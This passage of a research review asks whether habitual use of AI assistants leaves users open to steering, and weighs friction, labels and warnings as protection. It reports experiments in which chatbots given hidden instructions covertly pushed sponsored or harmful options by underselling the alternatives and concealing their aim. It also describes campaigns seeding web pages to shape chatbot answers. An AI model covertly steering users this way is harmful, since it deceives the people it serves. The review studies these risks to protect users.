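One argument for protecting Ruth's judgement is that she can't see all the harm short answers might do. She knows how long an explanation takes to read, but not which short answer leaves out a fact that would have changed her mind. She also decides about one question at a time. Each quick answer may be worth having, but if the carry-over effect is real, the harm builds up over thousands of them, and no single question gives her a reason to consider it. People often have long-term wishes that conflict with what they ask for in a hurry, and respecting them means considering both.

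For most questions, an assistant can give an answer that is both short and candid. "Probably eczema, but ringworm can look the same" takes one line and tells Ruth about an alternative she might never have thought of. A spreadsheet formula needs even less of a caveat, since she will soon find out if it doesn't work.

The ballot measure is a harder case, because a one-line recommendation leaves out the argument for the other side. The case for protecting her judgement is stronger here because she will probably never learn whether the advice was sound, the result affects other people, and a fair summary of both sides would take her about a minute to read. If the assistant offers that summary and she still wants only a recommendation, it would be hard to justify the assistant pressing her further. The assistant could also ask her once, when she isn't in a hurry, which subjects she wants to think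 through for herself. Her answer would be a better guide to the reliance she endorses than her haste or her ratings.

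## Can advertisers and other third parties exploit uncritical use?

Someone can try to influence Ruth without running her assistant. A dishwasher maker can pay for a place in the assistant or publish material for it to find. A fraudster can phone her without involving the assistant, but her use of it helps him only if the carry-over effect is real.

### An assistant with books to sell

The most direct evidence on advertisers comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which reports two preregistered experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it. The software secretly designated a random fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore on average no better or worse than the others, and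 someone choosing at random would have picked one 20% of the time.

In the first experiment, some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books at the top. Others told a chatbot what they liked to read, and it listed suggestions with the sponsored book first. One version of the chatbot described every book neutrally, while another had instructions to steer people towards the sponsored one. The second experiment tested two more versions of the persuasive chatbot. One came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and the other had instructions to hide what it was doing.

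Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search page, sponsored books first** | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| **Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first** | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
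| **Persuasive chatbot** | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| **Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels** | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| **Persuasive chatbot told to hide its aim** | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The persuasive chatbot differed from the search page in both its format and its instructions, so the gap between 61.2% and 22.4% reflects both. Comparing it with the neutral chatbot isolates the effect of the instructions, which added 34.4 points. Changing the format added only 4.4 points, which could have been due to chance. If the instructions put nobody off the sponsored books, they persuaded nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else (34.4 of every 73.2). The five models behind the chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were about equally effective.

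The persuasive chatbot relied heavily on underselling the alternatives. It wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, which it often described flatly or with a caveat. Flat descriptions and caveats were the tactics most strongly associated with success, but the association may not be causal because the models chose their own tactics. Demonstrably false praise was rare. Ruth could check everything her assistant told her about the sponsor's dishwasher and find no mistakes, because the bias was in a passing remark that some owners find the rival model noisy.

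### How much people cared about the book

Participants could swap their book for $1, an amount Salvi and colleagues chose because almost everyone in a pilot study took $2. Between 61% and 70% of each group took the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Most participants therefore cared little about the book they chose, and people with weak preferences are easy to steer.

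The researchers instead infer from the swap that the persuasive chatbot had created real conviction, reasoning that people would have abandoned a choice they had merely been pushed into. People who had talked to the chatbot kept their book 37.6% of the time, compared with 33.1% for those who had used the search page, a difference that could be due to chance. But the sponsored books were as good as the others, so people who didn't much mind which novel they got would also have kept a sponsored one as often as any other. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about 5 points.

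The sponsor would still have benefited from steering. If people kept sponsored and unsponsored books equally often, about 23 in every 100 users of the persuasive chatbot kept a sponsored book (0.612 × 0.376), compared with 8 in 100 users of the neutral one (0.268 × 0.303). The choices were also real as far as participants knew, because the researchers found out only after collecting the data that they couldn't supply the books. They paid people the retail price instead.

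A dishwasher costs far more than a novel, so Ruth would probably take more care over it, but she knows less about dishwashers than regular readers know about books. The experiment can't show which matters more. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, which removed a careful shopper's best protection.

### Labels and concealment

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the margin of error runs from a 15.2-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. The warning and labels may have helped modestly, but more than half of the people who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book. This comparison is also weaker than the others because the groups with and without labels came from separate experiments run a few weeks apart.

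Only 39.9% of the people who saw the labels reported any bias. Some may have noticed a label but not counted openly sponsored promotion as bias. A label also identifies the paid-for book but doesn't show that the lukewarm description of the next book serves the same sponsor.

Telling the chatbot to hide its aim made it less persuasive. Its advantage over the neutral chatbot shrank from 34.4 points to 13.8, while its detection score fell from 14.3 points above the neutral chatbot's to 5.9. Both differences shrank by about 60%, so concealment brought no more influence for a given amount of detection, much as Velez and colleagues found with covert political remarks. A company might still choose concealment, since people noticed bias in the covert chatbot hardly more often than in the neutral one.

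### When the advice is bad for the user

Real sponsors don't choose their products at random, and some sell things that buyers would be better off without. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that promoted harmful options. The 233 participants each considered three imaginary situations, either financial or emotional. They rated four options, discussed them with an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

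In financial situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker, one option suited the buyer, while the others exceeded the budget, hid the cost of a subscription or showed signs of a scam. In emotional situations, such as a quarrel with a close friend, the good option was to deal with the problem, and the bad ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself. One group of participants had a neutral assistant. A second group's assistant had a hidden goal of steering them toward a particular bad option, and a third group's had the same goal plus a list of manipulative tactics.

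| | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial: moved to a harmful option** | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| **Financial: moved to the best option** | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| **Emotional: moved to a harmful option** | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| **Emotional: moved to the best option** | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for the first row, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the hidden goal, so the gap is either 33 or 26 points. Some of the moves counted as harmful were switches from one bad option to another, and some of the people who made them were no worse off. The list of tactics made no detectable difference to people's choices, so anyone who can write an assistant's hidden instructions can apparently manipulate its users without knowing any psychology.

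Most participants thought the manipulative assistants were helpful, including 86.8% of those who discussed money with the one that had only a hidden goal. The researchers didn't ask about ulterior motives, but 13.2% of that group mentioned signs of them. The share was 28.9% when the assistant also had the list of tactics. The tactics seem to have made the assistant look more suspicious without making it more effective.

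This experiment shows that people can come to prefer a bad option, but not that they would pay for it, because no participant spent money or faced the consequences of their choice. Participants also weren't using the assistant reflexively, since they had assessed every option before the conversation began and the whole study took about an hour. Those who trusted AI more tended to make worse financial decisions, consistent with the trust effect, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

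### How advertisers reach assistants

In both experiments, the researchers wrote the assistant's instructions. Third parties usually have less control, but they increasingly advertise in AI products. ChatGPT began carrying ads in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by late October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, though The Information puts the number of countries at 83. Salvi and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Google had put ads in its AI search summaries.

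OpenAI selects advertisements using a language model that works out what a user wants over several turns of a conversation, and advertisers then compete in an auction, according to Osmundson (2026) in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, describes OpenAI's tests of advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is still working on a reply. Unlike the covert political remarks, which needed a suitable point in the conversation, an advertisement bought at auction can appear just when Ruth is asking about dishwashers.

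These advertisements are sponsored placements, so the nearest comparison in Salvi's experiments is the neutral chatbot that showed sponsored books first. It was hardly more effective than a search page. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) mentions complaints on LinkedIn from advertising agencies that they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT advertisements. These complaints fit Salvi's result, but they are weak evidence.

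But weak results also give a company a reason to let sponsors influence the answers themselves. At the end of August, ChatGPT's advertising was earning money at an annual rate of $1 billion from more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is at most about a dollar a year per weekly user. If the results for books carried over, even covert persuasion would raise the share of people choosing a sponsored product from about 27% to 41%. These figures are evidence of an incentive, but they don't show that any company has acted on it.

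### Writing for the chatbot

Outsiders can also influence an assistant without paying its maker. Many assistants search the web and summarise what they find, so a new page can change their answers. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots had given only basic facts about him and left out his interest in helping small businesses. After he published a set of questions and answers on his campaign website, the chatbots began to connect his personal history with his policies.

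Larger efforts are under way. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning organisation that encourages people to stand for office, has built a system called CampSight. Its chief technology officer, Jordan Haines, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over how chatbots describe them. The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION CAMPAIGNS*, summarising a Reuters investigation, describes a proposal for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger for governor of Massachusetts, to create hundreds of pieces of policy material to influence ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

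A new web page should affect an assistant's answer most when few other pages cover the subject. If an assistant finds four pages about a candidate for the state legislature and the candidate adds another, he has written 20% of its evidence, whereas a page about a presidential candidate competes with thousands of others. Anthropic found that people most often want help deciding how to vote in obscure contests, and those are the contests where a campaign can most easily shape the answer.

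If Lloyd's page is accurate, it isn't manipulation, and voters may be better informed because of it. The risk is that they won't know the claims come from him. On his website, Ruth would know that a candidate was praising himself and could discount it. If her assistant repeats the same claim in a neutral tone, she may take it for an independent judgement. Careful use could make a real difference here, because a user who opens the assistant's sources may find that they all lead back to the campaign.

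The number of votes such content changes is unknown. Altering a chatbot's answer does not necessarily change a vote, and Haines has an interest in saying that the tactic works. The potential audience is large, though. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and 42% of those users, or about a fifth of all adults, searched for information with them. McQue also reports that chatbots have recommended candidates and given incorrect information about voting.

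### Habit and fraud before AI assistants

The man posing as Ruth's bank doesn't need any of this, because he speaks to her directly. The closest evidence on whether habit makes people easier to deceive comes from research on phishing, in which fraudsters use a false identity to trick people into revealing personal information or clicking a harmful link. Arun Vishwanath, a communication researcher, carried out several of these studies.

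*Habitual Facebook users* (2014) summarises a study that began with a survey of 150 students, including questions about their Facebook use. Six weeks later, each student received a friend request from a fake account, which two weeks after that asked for their student number, email username and date of birth. Students were more likely to accept the request and hand over the information if they used Facebook often, had many friends there and struggled to control their use.

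University at Buffalo's *Social media alert* (2014), which seems to describe the same experiment, reports that one in five students accepted the friend request. If it is the same experiment, the findings depend on only about 30 people who were deceived. The survey's measure of habit also differs from the sense used here. It asked students whether their use had "gotten out of control" and whether they became irritable when friends didn't respond, according to MediaPost's *Habitual Facebook Users More Likely to Fall for Scams* (2014). Ruth asks her forty questions a day automatically, but she isn't distressed when she can't ask them.

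The second study comes closer to examining habitual and reflexive use together. Vishwanath (2015), in *Examining the Distinct Antecedents of E-Mail Habits*, sent people a simulated phishing email and compared their responses with their email habits and how they had processed the message. Careful processing reduced the risk only slightly. Strong habits combined with reliance on simple cues were associated with a fourfold increase in the likelihood of victimisation.

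If 10% of careful people with weak habits fell for the email, a fourfold increase could mean 40% (four times the probability) or about 31% (four times the odds). Either would be a large effect, but the figure combines habit with shallow thinking, so we can't tell from it how much habit adds alone. Vishwanath also measured people's habits instead of assigning them, and found that habits were related to conscientiousness and emotional stability. These traits could have affected both how people used email and how they responded to the fraud.

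Vishwanath argues in the University at Buffalo's *Focusing on user habits key to preventing email phishing* (2015) that habit is separate from the way people process information. A person may be able to recognise a fraudulent email and still open it because she opens emails whenever her phone buzzes. Habitual use could therefore make someone vulnerable even if her judgement had not worsened.

Other phishing studies suggest that habit is only part of the explanation. In *Individual processing of phishing emails*, Harrison, Svetieva and Vishwanath sent a real phishing email to 194 people and concluded that attention and careful thought protected them. They asked about this after the attack, so knowing the outcome may have influenced people's answers. In *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth sent more than 1,200 students a link to party photographs that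 didn't exist. Of those who received it by email, 20% clicked, compared with 42.5% of those who received it on Facebook. The most common reason students gave was curiosity, at 34%. Clicking out of curiosity isn't simply routine, although people may not recognise their own habits well enough to report them.

### How far phishing resembles AI use

In Vishwanath's studies, people with strong Facebook habits were more likely to fall for a fraud on Facebook, and those with strong email habits were more likely to fall for one by email. If the same pattern holds for AI, people with a strong habit of using an assistant will more readily accept a sponsor's or a campaign's message when it arrives through the assistant. The studies didn't show that habitual Facebook users also fell for frauds elsewhere, so they don't support the idea that habitual assistant users will be easier to deceive by phone.

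Phishing is an imperfect comparison even for steering within the assistant. A phishing message comes from an impostor, so a careful reader may notice a strange address or an odd request, whereas a sponsored answer comes from the assistant Ruth chose, in its usual style. Care may therefore protect people less against steering by an assistant than against phishing, and the difference between careful and habitual users could be smaller.

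### Are habitual users easier to steer?

Covert steering works, and most people don't notice it. Salvi's and Sabour's experiments can't show whether it works better on habitual or reflexive users, because they varied what the assistant did, not how people used it. Among Salvi's participants, 36.5% used an AI assistant every day, but the main comparisons don't separate them from the rest. Separating them would leave about 150 daily users in each condition, enough to detect only a large difference, and people who use an assistant daily don't necessarily use it unreflectively.

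A better test would compare how much persuasion changes the choices of reflexive and careful users. Suppose it raises the share who choose a sponsored product from 30% to 70% among reflexive users, and from 25% to 50% among careful users. The increase is 40 points for reflexive users and 25 for careful ones, so the sponsor gains 15 points from the lack of care. If both shares rose by 35 points, the sponsor would be exploiting its control of the assistant, and uncritical use would add little.

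Either result is plausible. A careful shopper might ask why one dishwasher got three sentences and its rival got one, or look for reviews elsewhere. But someone who reads every word of a biased comparison still sees only what the assistant chose to include. If those omissions matter more than how carefully she reads, Ruth would gain more from spending another five minutes on a source the sponsor hasn't paid than on the assistant's answer.

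## Do pauses and required thinking steps protect users?

Reading an answer more carefully can't reveal what the assistant left out, but it should help Ruth catch mistakes that she is able to recognise. Many designers therefore propose adding friction, a deliberate delay, step or question that makes an interaction less effortless. Friction that requires some thinking is a cognitive forcing function. If the momentary effect is real, friction should make people accept fewer wrong answers. It can take at least four forms:

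| Kind of friction | What Ruth would see | What should change in her thinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay** | The answer appears after 20 seconds | She has time to form her own view, if she uses it |
| **Confirmation** | A button asks whether she wants to use the answer | She makes a decision where she would have acted automatically |
| **Reflective question** | The assistant asks what its comparison might leave out | She looks for a particular weakness |
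| **Own answer first** | She must type her own guess before the answer appears | She has something to compare the answer with, and notices if they disagree |

Answering first also addresses the problem Pham and colleagues describe, in which an AI's suggestion keeps people from thinking of alternatives. If Ruth types "ringworm?" before the assistant suggests eczema, she already has an alternative in mind.

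### The first experiment with AI advice

Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested similar steps with AI advice. In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some versions showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three "forcing" versions instead made people either click to see the suggestion, choose for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

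When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people without AI found it 49% of the time. Forcing therefore undid a little under half of the harm from the AI's mistakes (19 of 41 percentage points). The researchers detected no difference between the three forcing versions, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than waiting.

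Forcing made almost no difference to overall success, which was 57% with it and 56% without. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, we can work out roughly how people did on the rest:

without forcing: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72%

with forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67%

These measures helped people when the AI was wrong but hurt them when it was right, which offset most of the gain. People may have rejected some good suggestions or, in the version where they had to click a button to see suggestions, never asked for them.

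Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. This is a correlation, and average ratings hardly differed. On a five-point scale of how much they would like to use the system, people rated the forcing versions 3.62 and the others 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers concluded that forcing mainly helped people high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people's success at choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%. But the two groups benefited about equally in finding the ingredient to remove, with gains of 21 and 17 points. The people who enjoy thinking also liked the forcing versions less than others did.

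### Is waiting enough?

Delaying replies is the easiest way to slow users down, but people may not use the time to think. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 Americans use GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks, with a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply began. The length of the wait had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent, how often they copied the AI's text, or how much they trusted the AI.

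Longer waits raised ratings of the replies' thoughtfulness, from 5.8 out of 7 among people who waited 2 seconds to about 6.1 among those who waited 9 or 20 seconds, although the same model wrote all the replies. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only 5 described using the time to plan or reread. The experiment didn't measure whether people caught errors. But if a pause makes an answer seem more carefully considered, it could help a persuader.

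*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the effect of thinking from that of waiting. The 398 participants wrote an essay about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had no AI and another had an ordinary chatbot. A third group used a system called Engage-to-Unlock, which began with a chatbot in a teaching mode. A participant's draft had to contain a position and a supporting argument before the system offered a chatbot that would write text. Each person in the fourth group got the writing chatbot after the same delay as someone in the third group, regardless of what their own draft contained.

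Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources, without help. Half misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Same delay, no requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of essay copied from the AI** | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| **Flawed passages both spotted and correctly diagnosed** | 38% | 44% | 45% |
| **Minutes spent judging passages** | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

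Requiring people to engage made them faster at judging the passages, but not measurably more accurate. All four groups judged between 62% and 66% of the passages correctly. When people in the Engage-to-Unlock group spotted a flaw, they identified its type more often than users of the ordinary chatbot did (90% against 78%), but they had no detectable advantage across all the flawed passages. The delay alone reduced copying by about as much as the engagement requirement did.

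The comparison between thinking and waiting is imperfect. Su and colleagues recruited the fourth group separately, after the others had finished, and a faulty timer kept 14 of its 94 members from getting the writing chatbot when they should have. People in that group could also use the teaching chatbot while they waited, so they weren't only waiting. Still, the result gives little reason to think that working on a subject first makes people much better at spotting bad evidence about it.

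### Which questions make people think?

Reflective questions vary so much that a result for one kind may not apply to another. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds in an experiment with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group answered short quizzes about the plan's assumptions. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a control group did neither.

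People who examined assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who considered what might go wrong missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment shows that the choice of question matters, but not that either question is better than none. People rated answering both questions as the most helpful, though it had no detectable advantage in accuracy.

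A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, reversed the ranking of the groups. In it, people who examined assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging a plan correctly. The ranking of the tasks also reversed, so that plans with errors became the easier ones to judge. The researchers may have coded right and wrong answers the opposite way round in this analysis. If so, examining assumptions roughly doubled the odds of a correct judgement. Until someone checks the data, the experiment is weak evidence that examining assumptions either helps or harms judgement.

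*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

Some friction takes people's attention away from the subject. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short texts with an ordinary chatbot, with no AI, and with six chatbots that added friction to every exchange. One replied only with questions, another required a tentative answer first, and a third blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys. All six made people feel that the writing was more their own, but also increased their workload. On average, people took longer with each of the six than when writing without AI.

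After a break, people remembered 38% of what they had written with the ordinary chatbot and 88% of what they had written alone. The chatbot that only asked questions raised recall to about 78%, while the one that required users to answer first did not improve it. Recall is a measure of involvement, and the experiment didn't test whether people caught mistakes. With only 24 participants, it could have missed modest differences between the designs.

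### Lessons from research on false headlines

Misinformation researchers have tested lighter versions of the reflective question. In *Pausing to Consider Why a Headline Is True or False Can Help Reduce the Sharing of False News*, Fazio (2020) asked some participants to explain how they knew a headline was true or false before saying whether they would share it. They were less willing to share false headlines than people who gave no explanation, and about as willing to share true ones. The benefit was weaker for headlines they had already seen during the study.

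An accuracy prompt requires even less of people. Researchers might ask someone to judge whether one unrelated headline is accurate, hoping that the person will keep accuracy in mind afterwards. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) sent such a prompt to more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared links to unreliable sites, and the average quality of the news sources they shared afterwards rose. Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with about 27,000 participants, and found that accuracy prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by about 10% relative to a control group.

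Prompts to think about accuracy mainly affect what people share. People sometimes share a headline they would recognise as false if they stopped to consider it, and a reminder helps them use what they already know. Similarly, a prompt might help a user notice that a claim about her taxes contradicts last year's bill. It can't help her judge whether a dishwasher is noisy if she knows nothing about that model.

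An accuracy prompt is a nudge, a change in how choices are presented that steers behaviour without removing options or changing incentives much. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies of nudges, on subjects from food to finance, and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none, which can make a useless nudge appear to work. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for this bias, and the estimate fell to 0.04 standard deviations, with a range of uncertainty that reached zero.

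Maier and colleagues found that the effects of nudges varied considerably between studies, so despite the correction, some nudges may work well while many do nothing. A step that people can't skip is also stronger than a typical nudge. But research on friction in AI has some of the features that let publication bias distort results, including small samples and many outcomes per study, so the positive effects it reports may shrink when other teams repeat the studies.

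### When friction costs more than it saves

Pauses and required thinking steps take time. They also make people suspicious, so they reject some good answers. Suppose Ruth gets 100 answers, of which 5 are wrong. Without a thinking step, she catches 1 wrong answer and rejects 1 good one. With a 20-second thinking step before each answer, she catches 3 wrong answers and rejects 5 good ones. These rates are invented, but the pattern resembles the one in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment.

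| | No friction | A step before every answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers caught, of 5** | 1 | 3 |
| **Good answers rejected, of 95** | 1 | 5 |
| **Correct decisions, of 100** | 95 | 93 |
| **Extra time** | None | 33 minutes |

The step halves her overreliance, from four wrong answers accepted to two, but she makes fewer correct decisions overall. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. If rejecting a good answer wastes 10 minutes while she looks for another, and accepting a wrong one costs her *L* minutes, then the step saves, in minutes:

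2*L* − (4 × 10) − 33

This is positive only if a wrong answer loses her more than about 37 minutes. If 1 answer in 100 were wrong, and she still caught errors and rejected good answers at the same rates, a wrong answer would have to lose her more than three hours.

Friction is much more worthwhile when it appears only where errors are likely or would do serious harm. Suppose 20 of the 100 answers concern money, health or voting, and 3 of the 5 errors are among them. Adding a step before only those 20 would catch 1.2 more errors on average, cause 0.7 more wrong rejections and take under 7 minutes. The step would be worthwhile if a wrong answer were worse than losing about 12 minutes, and wrong answers on these subjects are usually far worse than that. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also proposes friction at critical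 decision points but doesn't test it.

The thinking step looks less worthwhile if the errors come from a persuader. A sponsor can make a misleading answer harder to spot than an honest mistake, so Ruth would catch fewer errors while spending just as long and rejecting just as many correct answers. But the answers a persuader most wants to alter may be the ones where an error would harm Ruth most, so each catch could matter more.

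### Clicking through

If the assistant put a thinking step before each of Ruth's forty daily answers, she would see it 1,200 times a month. At the same error rate, 1,140 of those steps would delay a good answer. People stop paying attention to things that repeatedly prove irrelevant, which psychologists call habituation. Studies have found it in people who repeatedly see the same computer security warning. The approval fatigue that Anthropic describes among Claude Code's users may be another example.

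Confirmation should be the most vulnerable to habituation, because a click requires no thought about the answer. Ruth would soon press the button as automatically as she opens the assistant. A required guess is harder to give without thinking, but it could become automatic too. In Chen and Gero's experiment, one of the chatbots required prompts of at least 20 words. Within an hour-long session, one participant padded theirs with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies.

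Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe some remedies from security research. Changing a warning's appearance slows habituation, and people are much less likely to disregard a message that appears at a quiet moment than one that interrupts another task. Designs that temporarily block a risky action have made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest required thinking steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve a decision. That would also reduce habituation, but someone has to choose those cases, and a company that earns money from sponsored recommendations has little reason to interrupt people just before they accept one.

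None of the 2026 experiments described here followed people for weeks, so they measured the effects of pauses and required thinking steps only while these were new. The effects could be much smaller on someone who has seen the same question a thousand times. Required thinking might also eventually become a useful habit, so that Ruth would start guessing before she looked even when nothing required it, but no one has tested that either.

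### Does friction help against a persuader?

Most of this research measures mistakes in tasks, such as picking the wrong ingredient or overlooking a missing step, rather than resistance to a persuader. Poonsiriwong and colleagues directly tested forcing against a manipulative assistant. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used tactics such as flattery and favouring particular brands. A separate program monitored the conversation. When it detected a tactic, it warned some participants and prompted them to reflect. Others got the same kind of warning but had to write a response.

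People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations with no protection, 53.7% with the warning alone, and 63.0% when they also had to respond. Only the reduction from the warning alone was statistically significant. The required response may have used attention that people needed for the recommendation. But each group had only about 30 people, and the difference between the two warning groups could be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that forced thinking adds protection, though it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

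The experiment also can't show what a thinking step would do by itself, because every version of the program told people about manipulative tactics. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in which live disclosures greatly reduced a manipulative chatbot's influence. That test can't show the effect of a thinking step either, because it tested information about the manipulation and not required thinking.

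Many persuasion experiments provide indirect evidence on whether giving one's own answer first protects users, because they collect participants' answers before the AI tries to persuade them in order to measure change. AI advisers still changed many participants' minds in the studies by Sabour's and Jones's teams and in the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) likewise found that people gave up judgements they had already reasoned through when an AI made a personalised argument, even though they did not rate its advice as significantly more correct.

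Committing to an answer first is not enough to stop a persuasive assistant. It might still reduce the assistant's influence, but these experiments can't show that, because everyone in them answered first. It might also make people cling to a mistaken view when the assistant offers a good correction. In Su and colleagues' experiment, people who had to state a position before they could use the writing chatbot included fewer counterarguments in their essays than people who had an ordinary chatbot from the start.

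A fairly simple experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of the participants for their opinion before a conversation with an assistant and let the other half begin immediately. In each half, the assistant would argue for a true claim with some people, argue for a false claim with others, and discuss something unrelated with the rest. Researchers could then measure how much each argument changed people's opinions by comparing their final opinions with those of the people who had the unrelated conversation, without asking everyone for an opinion at the start. If answering first improves judgement, it should reduce the influence of the false claims more than that of the true ones.

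## Do warnings, labels and training protect users?

A warning takes only a few seconds to read and alerts Ruth that someone is trying to influence her, whereas a thinking step only slows her down. Telling people in advance that a message will try to persuade them is called forewarning, and psychologists have studied it since at least 1961. The usual explanation for its effect is that people start counterarguing early, recalling reasons for their own view and preparing objections before the message arrives.

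### How forewarning works

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, combined 17 experiments in which some people received a warning before a persuasive message and others received only the message. The warning made people about 0.4 SD less persuaded on average, and nearly all the experiments found a reduction.

Before a message arrives, a warning can move people towards the position they expect to hear. In 20 experiments that measured attitudes at that point, the shift was 0.37 SD. Wood and Quinn suggest that agreeing early spares people the embarrassment of being persuaded later. The shift occurred when people expected to hear from an expert but not from a peer, and it doesn't seem to last once the message has been delivered.

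Forewarning seems to require attention. In three experiments, people who did an unrelated task, such as arithmetic, between the warning and the message were no harder to persuade than people who had received no warning. In two of those experiments, the same warning reduced persuasion by about 1.5 standard deviations among people who were free to think in the interval. The groups were small, most with 20 to 40 people, but the pattern suggests that warnings may not protect reflexive users. Someone who reads a warning between two phone calls, for example, may never prepare the objections that would have protected them.

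### A short warning about chatbots

Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a four-sentence forewarning about AI in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They told participants that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

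In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale. Across both experiments, the warning reduced attitude change by 48.1%, with a margin of error from 36.8% to 59.5%. People who saw no warning moved 8.42 points on average on a 100-point scale, so the warning would leave:

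8.42 × (1 − 0.481) ≈ 4.4 points

The percentage reduction is more reliable than the reduction in points. Attitude change without a warning varied widely between topics, and when the researchers averaged the reductions in points instead of percentages, they got about 2 points rather than 4. Some of the 8.4-point change without a warning may not have been persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time. If 2 points of change would have occurred without any persuasion, the warning cut persuasion from 6.4 points to 2.4, or by 63%.

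General trust in AI fell by less than 1 point out of 100, which could have been due to chance. People seem to have become more careful in that conversation without losing trust in AI in general.

Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and this more specific one by 3.5, which was not a detectable difference, though the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the added detail. The result is useful because a school or an election office could issue the general warning without knowing what any particular persuader wants.

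### Why a warning can work where a label fails

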